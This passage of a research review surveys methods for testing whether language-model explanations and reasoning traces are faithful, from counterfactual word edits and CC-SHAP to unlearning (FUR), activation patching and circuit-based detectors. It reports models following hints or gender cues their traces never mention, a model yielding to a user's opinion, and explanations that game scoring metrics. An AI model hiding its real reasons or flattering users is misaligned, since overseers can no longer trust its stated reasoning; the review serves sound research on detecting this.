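Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "Just because X does not mean Y", so simple rules can turn X and Y into a new pair of sentences. In one case the model had answered "neutral", explaining that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". When given the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", which contradicts its explanation. For ComVE, the experimenter replaces the sensible sentence with the explanation and checks whether the model still picks out the nonsensical one.

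Between 7.7% and 9.7% of all e-SNLI examples failed, compared with 22.7% to 40.3% on ComVE. Much of that gap arises because the rules could rebuild every ComVE input but only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI ones. Among the e-SNLI inputs they could rebuild, the failure rate was about 17% to 24%. For CoS-E, the researchers could not write suitable rules. The test is also strict, because a real reason may be sufficient only alongside details that the explanation leaves out.

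### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (November 2023) that no existing test measures faithfulness, because the tests only compare a model's outputs. A model could produce an answer and a matching explanation through separate mechanisms that share no parameters. They therefore proposed the name "self-consistency tests" for the counterfactual-edit test, the cue test and the four tests that alter the written trace.

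Parcalabescu and Frank treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so failing a test is more informative than passing one. But they allow that a model could use shared parameters to give contradictory answers, so even the claim of necessity is open to question.

Siegel and colleagues replied that if an edit changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on the edited text in that context. The test can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They added that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. Contrast-consistent search, a method for identifying a model's knowledge from its activations, often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

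Pres and colleagues accept the label and treat self-consistency as a goal for training. In their framework, training can bring the model's descriptions closer to its behaviour, or the reverse. They warn that training on consistency alone can lead to trivial solutions, such as very cautious answers that never contradict each other.

The objection limits the counterfactual-edit test but does not overturn it. The test still gives evidence about which parts of the input mattered, though not about how "blue" led to "contradiction". A longer explanation could mention "blue" and still misdescribe its role.

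### Comparing attributions with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a replacement, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It measures each contribution as a Shapley value, which is how much the token's presence changes the probability of the output, averaged over trials that hide different combinations of the other tokens.

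Let φ_j be the Shapley value of token j. Its share of the total contribution is

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|.

For the explanation, the method calculates these shares for every word the model writes and averages them. If a_j is the share for the answer and e_j the average share for the explanation, then

CC-SHAP = Σ a_j e_j / (√Σ a_j² · √Σ e_j²).

The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares, and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the spider question has three relevant parts: the spiders, the beetles and the professor's hint. If their shares, which are invented here, are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the answer and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 for the explanation, the score is 0.32. It is low because the hint strongly influenced the answer but had little influence on the explanation.

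CC-SHAP fixes several practical problems with earlier tests. It needs no trained editor, doesn't rely on searching the explanation for particular words, and produces a score even when the answer never changes. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacted to inserted text, so most of the earlier tests of reasoning traces scored it at or near 0% or 100%. Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples each, and its results varied much less between repeated runs than those of other tests. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training. However, CC-SHAP takes about four minutes of computation per example.

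The objection still applies to the new metric, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. They claim only that it comes a step closer to the model's inner workings. The step is small because the method still treats the model as a black box. It edits the input by hiding tokens, then records output probabilities. They note that others could apply it to commercial models whose weights are not public.

CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation means. Suppose the professor's hint made the model write that spiders have six legs. The hint then contributes to both the explanation and the answer. If its share of the explanation rises to 0.7, with 0.15 each for the spiders and beetles, the score becomes 0.99, even though the trace never mentions the professor. A trace that falsely denied any influence from the hint could score just as well, because the model must read the hint to write such a denial.

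More recent evidence suggests that a similar comparison inside the model would not be enough either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace, then removed the shared features and measured the drop in the answer's probability. Above-median similarity made an above-median drop only 8% more likely than it would otherwise be. Two computations can therefore look alike even when the shared part has little effect on the answer.

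### Weighing each edit by its effect

Siegel and colleagues kept the inserted words but changed the scoring. They identified two faults in the binary test. A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because it then never omits an inserted word. The test also counts an edit as having an effect if it moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top label changes, but not if it moves the probability from 1% to 49%.

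Their revision measures the size of each shift by the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of label x before and after the edit. In one example, Llama 2 70B judged whether horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" left entailment at 0.1%, cut neutral from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%. The TVD is ½ × (0 + 0.701 + 0.708), or 0.70.

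The score, which they call the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the correlation between these shifts and the mentions. Let I_i be the TVD of edit i, and let M_i be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. Then

CCT = Σ (I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √[Σ (I_i − Ī)² · Σ (M_i − M̄)²],

where the bars mark averages. Four of the edits that Siegel and colleagues print for Llama 2 70B show how it works:

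| Inserted word | Top label changed? | Shift, I | Word in explanation? | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takeout ("a takeout person") | Yes | 0.92 | Yes | 1 |
| joyous | Yes | 0.70 | Yes | 1 |
| corrupt | No | 0.07 | No | 0 |
| badly | No | 0.02 | Yes | 1 |

The binary test covers only "takeout" and "joyous". The model mentioned both, so it passes on every scored edit. For the correlation, the average shift is 0.4275 and the average mention is 0.75. The numerator is 0.358 and the denominator is 0.677, so the score is 0.53. Without the unnecessary mention of "badly", it would be 0.98. If the model had repeated every word, M would be 1 throughout and the correlation would be undefined.

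The change in scoring reversed some conclusions. The next table gives results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them. ECQA is another set of common-sense questions.

| Collection | Changed predictions whose explanation omits the word (%) | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations were the most faithful by the binary test but the least faithful by the correlation. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words almost equally often. At all three model sizes, explanations written after the answer scored higher on e-SNLI but lower on ComVE than those written before it.

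### Long explanations and rare effects

A year later, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the same team (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can cheat the binary test. A model whose mentions have no statistical relation to what influenced it can still get a perfect score on that test, but can expect no more than 0 on the correlation. The team also found a fault in the correlation, its own revision, which depends heavily on how many of the edits matter.

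If a model mentions 80% of the words that change its prediction and 20% of those that don't, and the two kinds of word are equally common, the correlation between mentions and changed predictions is 0.60. If only one word changes the prediction for every 100 that don't, the correlation falls to 0.15, although the model mentions each kind at the same rate as before. Influential words are about this rare on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B. When they are so rare, unnecessary mentions do most to lower the correlation, so short explanations look more faithful than thorough ones.

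The binary score can also hide how few predictions changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version that equals 1 minus the failures as a share of all examples. If an edit changes the prediction in 2% of examples, this score cannot fall below 98%, whatever the explanations contain. The study therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edit when the prediction changes.

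Siegel and colleagues' second repair, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier that sorts influential words from the rest. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive. At each level they record the share of influential words mentioned and the share of other words mentioned. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 when mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 when they separate the two kinds of word perfectly. The rarity of influential words no longer affects the score directly, and a model can't raise its score just by writing more.

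Across 75 models, faithfulness rose with accuracy on every metric in the study, and within each model family it rose with size. Siegel and colleagues warn against applying this too widely, because on common-sense questions an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. That would not hold for a model that conceals its real reasons. They also point out that a model trained on such a metric could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words the test inserts. These results do not establish that the metrics rank faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

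### Editing concepts instead of words

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) edits whole concepts, such as a job candidate's gender or a patient's symptoms. More people want to know whether these influenced a model than whether single words like "joyous" or "takeout" did. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

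Matton and colleagues use GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and write new versions that change or remove one concept. The tested model answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed versions and its answers to the original. The concept's explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across all versions, that present it as an influence. Faithfulness for a question is the correlation between the two sets of effects. Because one question may contain only a few concepts, they use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

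This approach fixes three problems with word insertion. The edited questions read naturally, and the score covers explanations of both the original and edited questions. GPT-4o also judges whether an explanation treats a concept as a reason, while the earlier metrics counted any mention of the word.

The average score on 30 questions about social bias was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The older GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets, contrary to the trend that Siegel and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap widely (on the bias questions, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o).

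The results for individual concepts are more informative than the averages. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. All three models nearly always answered "Undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes, the situation was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. They infer that safety training had taught the models to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations concealed this.

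The same question shows a weakness of the score. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and their incomes 0.28, yet its explanations always cited the tasks and almost never the incomes. Its faithfulness score was still 0.72, because citing the most influential concept and ignoring an irrelevant one raised the correlation. A high score can therefore hide the omission a user would most want to know about. The method also depends on GPT-4o's edits, which sometimes contain errors, and it works less well when concepts are correlated with each other.

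### Predicting answers to changed questions

These metrics record whether an explanation cites a factor, but not whether it describes the factor's effect correctly. An explanation could cite "joyous" but wrongly imply that the word made the horses more likely to be scrawny. Simulatability addresses this by measuring whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to changed questions. Early studies used human readers, and more recent ones use a second language model, called the simulator.

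The model's trace gave spiders six legs and reached 42 after the professor suggested B. A reader of this trace will predict that the model also answers B without the hint, but it answers C, so the trace fails the test. If the experimenter keeps the hint and swaps the spiders for ants, the reader again predicts B and is probably right. The result depends on which changes the experimenter makes. In the dispute about omitted hints, this means an omission counts against a trace only if it misleads the reader about a change that someone cares about.

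Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability both to score traces and to train models. Let x be a question, r the trace and y the answer, and let y′ be the model's answer to a changed question x′. The score for a simulator g is

F = 1[g(x, r, y, x′) = y′],

which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good simulator might predict y′ without reading the trace, so Hase and Potts run it again without r and subtract that score. A difference of 1 means that the trace helped, and −1 that it misled. For general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", they keep only cases where the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer. The simulator then cannot succeed just by solving the new question itself.

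The training method has the model rewrite traces that mislead the simulator so that they acknowledge the cue's influence. The model then learns to prefer the rewritten versions. For gpt-oss-120b on sentence pairs, the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Letting the model reason more did little to help.

The gains were largely confined to cues in favour of an option, where the combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72%. With cues against an option, it rose only from 53% to 57%. For general changes to the question, the improvement was about two points, and training on cues did not carry over to them. On two of the four collections, even that gain came from answers becoming easier to predict without the trace. This is the second route to consistency that Pres and colleagues describe, in which the behaviour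 changes but the explanation does not become more informative.

A trace that predicts behaviour well can still describe the wrong process. After training, gpt-oss-120b was asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. In its trace, the model first argued that it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The simulator could now predict the answer without seeing the user's opinion. But the training had taught the model to write such statements, and the model may have settled on the user's answer before writing the argument against it.

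## Unlearning a reasoning step and other tests inside the model

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the model's knowledge intact, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the sentence or just didn't need to read it. In February 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed changing the model's weights instead of the text. They wanted to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether the trace matches the knowledge in the weights that produces the answer. They contrast this with contextual faithfulness, which edits to the text measure. Their paper on the test, called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), won an Outstanding Paper award that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

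### How FUR works

The model answers a question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace. If the answers match, a program splits the trace into sentences, each of which counts as a step. The experimenter takes a copy of the model, trains it for five rounds to make one step less likely, and asks the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful. The experimenter repeats this for each remaining step, starting from the original weights each time.

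For the spider question, the experimenter would erase the spider step from one copy of the model, the beetle step from a second and the final sum from a third. If the first copy now answers B when asked directly, the original model's answer depended on the knowledge in the spider step.

The erasing method comes from machine unlearning, which developers use to remove private or copyrighted material from a trained model. The simplest approach is to run training in reverse, changing the weights so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that this quickly ruins the model, which begins to write gibberish, because the updates stay strong even after it has forgotten the text. The paper's alternative, negative preference optimisation, weakens the updates as the text becomes less likely.

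Tutek and colleagues add a constraint that protects the model's other behaviour. Let s be the step to erase and c the question with any earlier steps. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities and p those of the copy in training. The training minimises

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β) + D_KL(p ‖ p₀), where r = p(s | c) / p₀(s | c).

The first term falls as the step becomes less likely, but it cannot go below 0. The strength of each update is proportional to 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The researchers set β to 0.1, so this factor falls slowly and is still 0.77 when the step has 1% of its original probability.

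The second term, the constraint, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over four steps from other questions. It grows if the copy starts to treat those steps differently. The researchers also changed only one weight matrix in each layer, of a kind that earlier work had linked to storing facts. Within a step, they targeted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. Before they added this restriction, models often could no longer write out any reasoning.

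FUR produces two scores. The hard score is 1 if erasing any single step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score measures how much probability the original answer loses when one particular step is erased.

### How often answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on about 230 questions from each of four collections, covering school science (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA), sports, and general knowledge (StrategyQA). For comparison, they ran a version of the error-insertion test on the same models. Each cell shows the percentage of traces counted as faithful, first by FUR and then by error insertion.

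| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

FUR gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. But their version of error insertion was weaker than the original. Lanham and colleagues had the model continue from the mistake, whereas Tutek and colleagues replaced one step and left the others in place, so the later steps still supported the original answer and may have stated it outright.

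The researchers checked the unlearning in three ways. Efficacy measures how much less likely the erased step became, and its average ranged from 19% to 72% across models and question collections. They did not aim for 100%, because a model that can no longer produce an ordinary sentence has probably lost some fluency too. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same collection whose answers stayed the same, and it averaged 95% or more in nearly every case. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, although they measured this for only ten traces per model and collection.

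The researchers also had the edited models write new traces. GPT-4o mini judged that these supported a different answer from the original trace in 67% to 94% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning had changed the reasoning and not just the final choice. But they included only cases where the edited model had changed its answer both with and without a trace, so most of the new traces could be expected to support a different answer.

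### Influential steps and convincing steps

To compare the soft score with human judgement, Tutek and colleagues asked 15 volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language processing, to rate 100 steps from the two Llama models. The volunteers saw the question, the model's answer and the whole trace, and rated from 1 to 5 how well one highlighted step supported the answer. The correlation between their ratings and the soft score was 0.15, and it rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

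This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. But the low figure could have other causes. Only one person rated each step, so differences between raters add noise. The sample also consisted mostly of steps with a large effect, which leaves less variation for the ratings to match. The study is good evidence that a reader can't reliably pick out the influential steps, but weaker evidence of how large the mismatch is.

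### Questions that FUR leaves out

FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Tutek and colleagues explain that otherwise one cannot confidently say the model uses the same reasoning both times. They suggest that later work could remove this limit by testing edited models with a trace, if those models change their answers consistently.

The limit excludes the questions for which the trace matters most. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its steps, its direct answer will often differ from the one it reaches with the trace, and FUR can't score the trace. Every trace that FUR can score would fail a complete truncation test, because removing the whole trace leaves the answer unchanged. Even a perfect FUR result would therefore provide little evidence of faithfulness on difficult tasks that a model must reason through in writing.

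The rule can also leave few traces to score. When Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to traces that did not acknowledge a professor's hint, 83 of Llama-3.2-3B's 158 traces on ARC-Easy qualified. For Llama-3-8B, only 28 of 318 did, largely because many of its traces were empty or broken.

Arithmetic is another gap in the unlearning test. Tutek and colleagues chose tasks in ordinary language because facts are easier to unlearn than calculation. In the spider trace, an experimenter might erase the model's knowledge of how many legs a spider has, but would find it harder to erase its ability to add 32 and 18 without damaging other sums.

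### One step is enough

The hard score counts a whole trace as faithful if erasing any one step changes the answer. If erasing the beetle step changes the answer, the trace passes even if the other two steps had no effect. Longer traces have more chances to pass because they have more steps.

The results are much lower for single steps than for whole traces. Erasing a step changed the answer in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and collection. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, 20% of steps changed the answer when erased, and 40% of traces contained at least one such step. Traces in that collection averaged about eight steps, so if each step had an independent 20% chance of changing the answer, more than 80% of traces would have contained one. The influential steps must therefore be concentrated in a minority of traces, possibly because the model was unsure of those answers and almost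 any disturbance could change them.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised score, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. The spider trace with one influential step would then score 1/3 instead of 1. This removes the advantage of long traces, but a trace can now lose points for harmless steps that introduce the question or repeat a result.

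Tutek and colleagues are more cautious about traces that fail the test. They list three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the unlearning did not work, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the trace was unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness. The bound holds only if the changed answers they observe come from erasing the right knowledge.

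### Damage that looks like faithfulness

Erasing one fact can damage others. A model that loses "a spider has eight legs" may also become less sure about scorpions or beetles. The specificity check would probably miss this, because 20 random science questions are unlikely to include one about a closely related animal. Tutek and colleagues point out that the check can also be too strict. Some of its questions, especially in the sports collection, depend on the fact being erased, so a changed answer may be a correct result of the unlearning.

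FUR counts a trace as faithful if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer, so even rare accidental changes add up. Erasing a step from Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA changed 1.8% of the answers to other questions. If accidents happened independently at that rate, a trace of average length (8.5 steps) would have a 14% chance of passing by accident, while FUR counted 22% of Phi-3-mini's traces as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated chance is 23%, and FUR counted 71% of traces as faithful. These rough estimates would be lower if accidents were concentrated in certain questions. They suggest that damage to the model could account for much of the weakest result but not the strongest.

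Tutek and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and the share of traces that pass, and conclude that the models' traces are generally faithful. But the correlation includes runs with unlearning strong enough to harm the model. In the strongest run for Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, 97% of traces passed, but a third of the answers to other questions also changed. Stronger unlearning would change more answers whether it removed the right fact or just did more damage.

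A better control is to erase something that should not matter. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues erased irrelevant knowledge and, separately, text with its words shuffled. Both controls produced substantial parametric faithfulness scores. This is the most serious objection to the published percentages, because some of the changed answers must come from the unlearning itself. They refine the metric to account for this effect rather than abandon it.

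### Shared knowledge and the written trace

If the unlearning is precise and erasing the spider fact changes the answer, the experimenter has shown that the model uses this fact when it answers directly. Applying that result to the trace assumes that the model reasons the same way when it writes one. Matching answers are only weak evidence of this, because a model could recall the answer in one case and calculate it in the other.

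FUR also doesn't test whether the written steps caused the answer. The model might use the spider fact internally, choose C, and then write a trace that mentions the same fact. This trace would be post-hoc but could still pass, which is consistent with Lanham and colleagues' point that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. But passing the test is not evidence that the model needed to write its reasoning down.

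Unlearning results are especially hard to interpret when the erased step states the answer. In one of the traces that Tutek and colleagues print, a step directly states the model's prediction, and erasing it made that prediction less likely. Training a model not to write "the answer is 50" may simply teach it to avoid 50, whether or not the sentence had any role in the reasoning.

A trace can also pass FUR while leaving out the most important influence because, as Sun and colleagues note, FUR covers only knowledge that the trace states. It can test the claim that spiders have six legs, but it can't reveal the professor's hint if the trace never mentions the professor. However, they found that training models to do well on FUR also tended to improve their scores on contextual tests.

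### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching changes the numbers passing through a network but not its weights. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used it in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* to compare what drives an answer with what drives its explanation. The paper appeared at EMNLP in 2025.

They run the model on the original question and on a version with a few words replaced so that the right answer changes. In one example, "blue curtains" becomes "red curtains". They then run the changed version again, but copy in the activation from one word position and one layer of the original run. The effect of that activation is

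effect = p(original output, after copying) − p(original output, changed question).

Repeating this for every position and layer gives one map of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps. It is similar to CC-SHAP. However, it also covers the model's layers and replaces words with natural alternatives instead of hiding them. On a common-sense task, patching gave the replaced words more weight than the rest of the sentence in nearly 95% of cases. With Shapley values, this happened in 12% of the changed versions.

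Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 examples from each of three tasks. Models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher than versions without this training. On common-sense questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with this training.

This score has the same basic weakness as CC-SHAP, because the two maps can be very similar even when the explanation is misleading. The explanations in this study also came after the answers, so the results don't show whether a model uses a trace it writes before answering.

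*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Its test takes a run with a trace, overwrites the activations at the trace's positions with activations from a run without one, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. As a placebo, it overwrites the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace. The placebo is needed because the method records any rise in probability as zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive average effect.

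A drop in probability can still come from general disruption, so *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer. In the spider question, if the experimenter copies in activations from a trace in which beetles have eight legs, a model that follows its steps should move from C to D, the option with 56 legs. Damage could also move the model off C, but there would be no particular reason to expect D. FUR lacks this safeguard because it counts a change to any other answer.

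### Comparing circuits with the trace

Unlearning and patching show whether a change has an effect. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead try to detect unfaithfulness in a single trace by comparing the trace with the computation that produced it. They use circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation and maps how its internal features contribute to the next word.

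Mapping a whole trace takes too much memory, so the method selects a few words in each sentence that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes what follows. A small neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, and the method links these lists into a graph of the internal reasoning. It then builds a second graph from the model's average activations for each written sentence. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs.

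Shen and colleagues trained and tested this detector on traces from Llama-3.1-8B that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It classified 69% to 78% of traces correctly across four sets of questions, compared with 53% to 74% for a judge model that read only the text. Internal evidence therefore seems to add information beyond what the text provides.

The method's contribution is less clear. Training pushes the two graphs apart for traces labelled unfaithful, so a larger distance for those traces is partly a product of the method. The labels also come from people who could not observe the model's reasoning, the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised about human ratings. The second graph represents the text through the model's own activations, so the method compares two internal descriptions and does not check whether a sentence accurately describes the circuit.

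The detector also transferred unevenly between subjects. On logic questions, a version trained on biomedical questions had about the same F1 score (which combines precision and recall) as one trained on logic. But in most transfers to or from algebra problems, the detector's F1 score was less than half of what it was when trained on the target subject. A detector that had learned a general sign of unfaithfulness should have transferred better.

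All these methods need access to a model's weights or activations, so outsiders can't run them on closed models such as Claude or GPT. The developers could, but outsiders would have to trust their results. The computation FUR requires limits its use even on open models. Tutek and colleagues needed 16 to 20 hours for each model and collection, and Zaman and Srivastava ran FUR on only the three smallest of their five models.

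## Do the tests agree with one another?

Tests that change the question, the trace or the model can give different verdicts on the same text, and sometimes they should. Take the spider question with the professor's hint, where the model writes that spiders have six legs, reaches 42 and answers B. Suppose the hint leads one model to write the false fact about spiders, and this model needs its written steps to reach B. Without them it answers C, even with the hint in the prompt. A second model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint and would answer B whatever it wrote. If every test worked perfectly, the verdicts would be:

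| Test | The model needs its steps to reach B | The hint settles the answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cue test | Fail | Fail |
| Filler test (later form) | Pass | Fail |
| Error-insertion test | Pass | Fail |
| Paraphrase test | Pass | Pass |
| Unlearning test | No score | Fail |
| A reader predicts the answer without the hint | Fail | Fail |

Both models wrote the same words. For the model that needs its steps, the cue test and the filler test disagree, and both are right because the trace leaves out the hint but the model still used the trace. The unlearning test gives no score for this model because it requires the same answer with and without a trace. Both models pass the paraphrase test, this one because it follows the meaning of its steps and the other because it ignores them.

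### Rescoring traces that failed the cue test

In their critique of the cue test, Zaman and Srivastava ran the filler and unlearning tests on traces that had failed it, keeping the hint in the prompt for both. The table adds up their counts over three sets of questions, or two for the larger models. They did not run the unlearning test on the larger models. Each cell shows the share of traces that passed and the number the test could score.

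| Model | Hint | Passed filler test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | Professor | 38% of 1,497 | 27% of 985 |
| gemma-3-4b | Metadata | 16% of 2,912 | 24% of 2,089 |
| gemma-3-4b | Black squares | 48% of 161 | 46% of 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Professor | 32% of 280 | 77% of 173 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Metadata | 44% of 253 | 67% of 132 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Black squares | 48% of 212 | 86% of 95 |
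| Llama-3-8B | Professor | 45% of 118 | 84% of 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Metadata | 51% of 139 | 73% of 55 |
| Llama-3-8B | Black squares | 50% of 16 | 56% of 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Professor | 9% of 193 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | 0.2% of 659 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Black squares | 37% of 38 | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | Professor | 27% of 165 | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | Metadata | 12% of 306 | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | Black squares | 61% of 116 | – |

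Many traces that failed the cue test therefore passed another test, but the share depends heavily on the model and the hint. Llama-3.3-70B could almost always follow a metadata hint without its trace, which is consistent with the idea that such hints reveal the answer. All three tests agreed in one case. On StrategyQA's general-knowledge questions, gemma wrote 83 traces that followed the professor's hint without acknowledging it, and none passed either of the other tests.

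Zaman and Srivastava describe gemma as the inverse of the Llama models, with higher filler scores and lower unlearning scores. Their counts support only the claim about unlearning scores. Gemma's unlearning score was lower than Llama-3.2-3B's for all nine combinations of hint and question set, but its filler score was higher for only three.

The comparison is also one-sided because it applies the filler test only to traces that failed the cue test. If 38% of gemma's traces that credit the professor also passed the filler test, a cue-test result would not help predict whether the model needed its trace. If 90% passed, the two tests would be closely related. The published figures are compatible with either result.

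### Training on one metric and measuring the others

Sun and colleagues compared metrics by training models on them. In their set-up, FaithMATE, a model writes 40 traces for each question and one metric scores them all. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. If two metrics measure the same thing, training on one should raise scores on the other.

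They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. The metrics were continuous versions of the four tests that alter the written trace, the share-of-steps version of the unlearning test, and CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on. They left out the cue test, the basis for most claims that traces are unfaithful, because its results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgement.

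Training on a metric that alters the trace raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the filler metric raised it most. On OpenBookQA, this produced 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning metric itself, while error insertion produced about 21%. On LogiQA, the filler metric produced 79% and truncation 23%.

In the other direction, training on the unlearning metric raised the other scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning metric is the more reliable training target, but the success rate in the first direction was 83%. The 85% also leaves out one LogiQA run, in which four of the five scores fell, and including it lowers the rate to 80%. The counts support a positive relation between the two kinds of metric, but not a clear difference between the two directions.

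Among the four metrics that alter the trace, improving one improved the others less reliably. Training on one of them raised another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Truncation and filler scores rose most often (28 of 36 cases each) and paraphrase scores least often (19 of 36). Training on error insertion lowered the paraphrase score in all six OpenBookQA runs but in only two of the six LogiQA runs.

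The researchers suggest that the paraphrase metric rewards a model for keeping its answer when its trace changes harmlessly, while the other three metrics reward it for reacting to changes. A model that has learned to react to an inserted error may also react to rewording.

They then tried to combine the gains by model merging, which adds together the weight changes from two separately trained models. The table shows their best pair, for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Higher is better for the first three scores, and 0 is best for the paraphrase score.

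| Model | Truncation | Error insertion | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Merging roughly doubled the truncation and filler scores of the two trained models, but it made the paraphrase score worse than the original model's, as it did for all six merged pairs. This would make sense if merging makes a model react more strongly to any change in its trace, in which case the higher truncation and filler scores need not mean more faithful reasoning.

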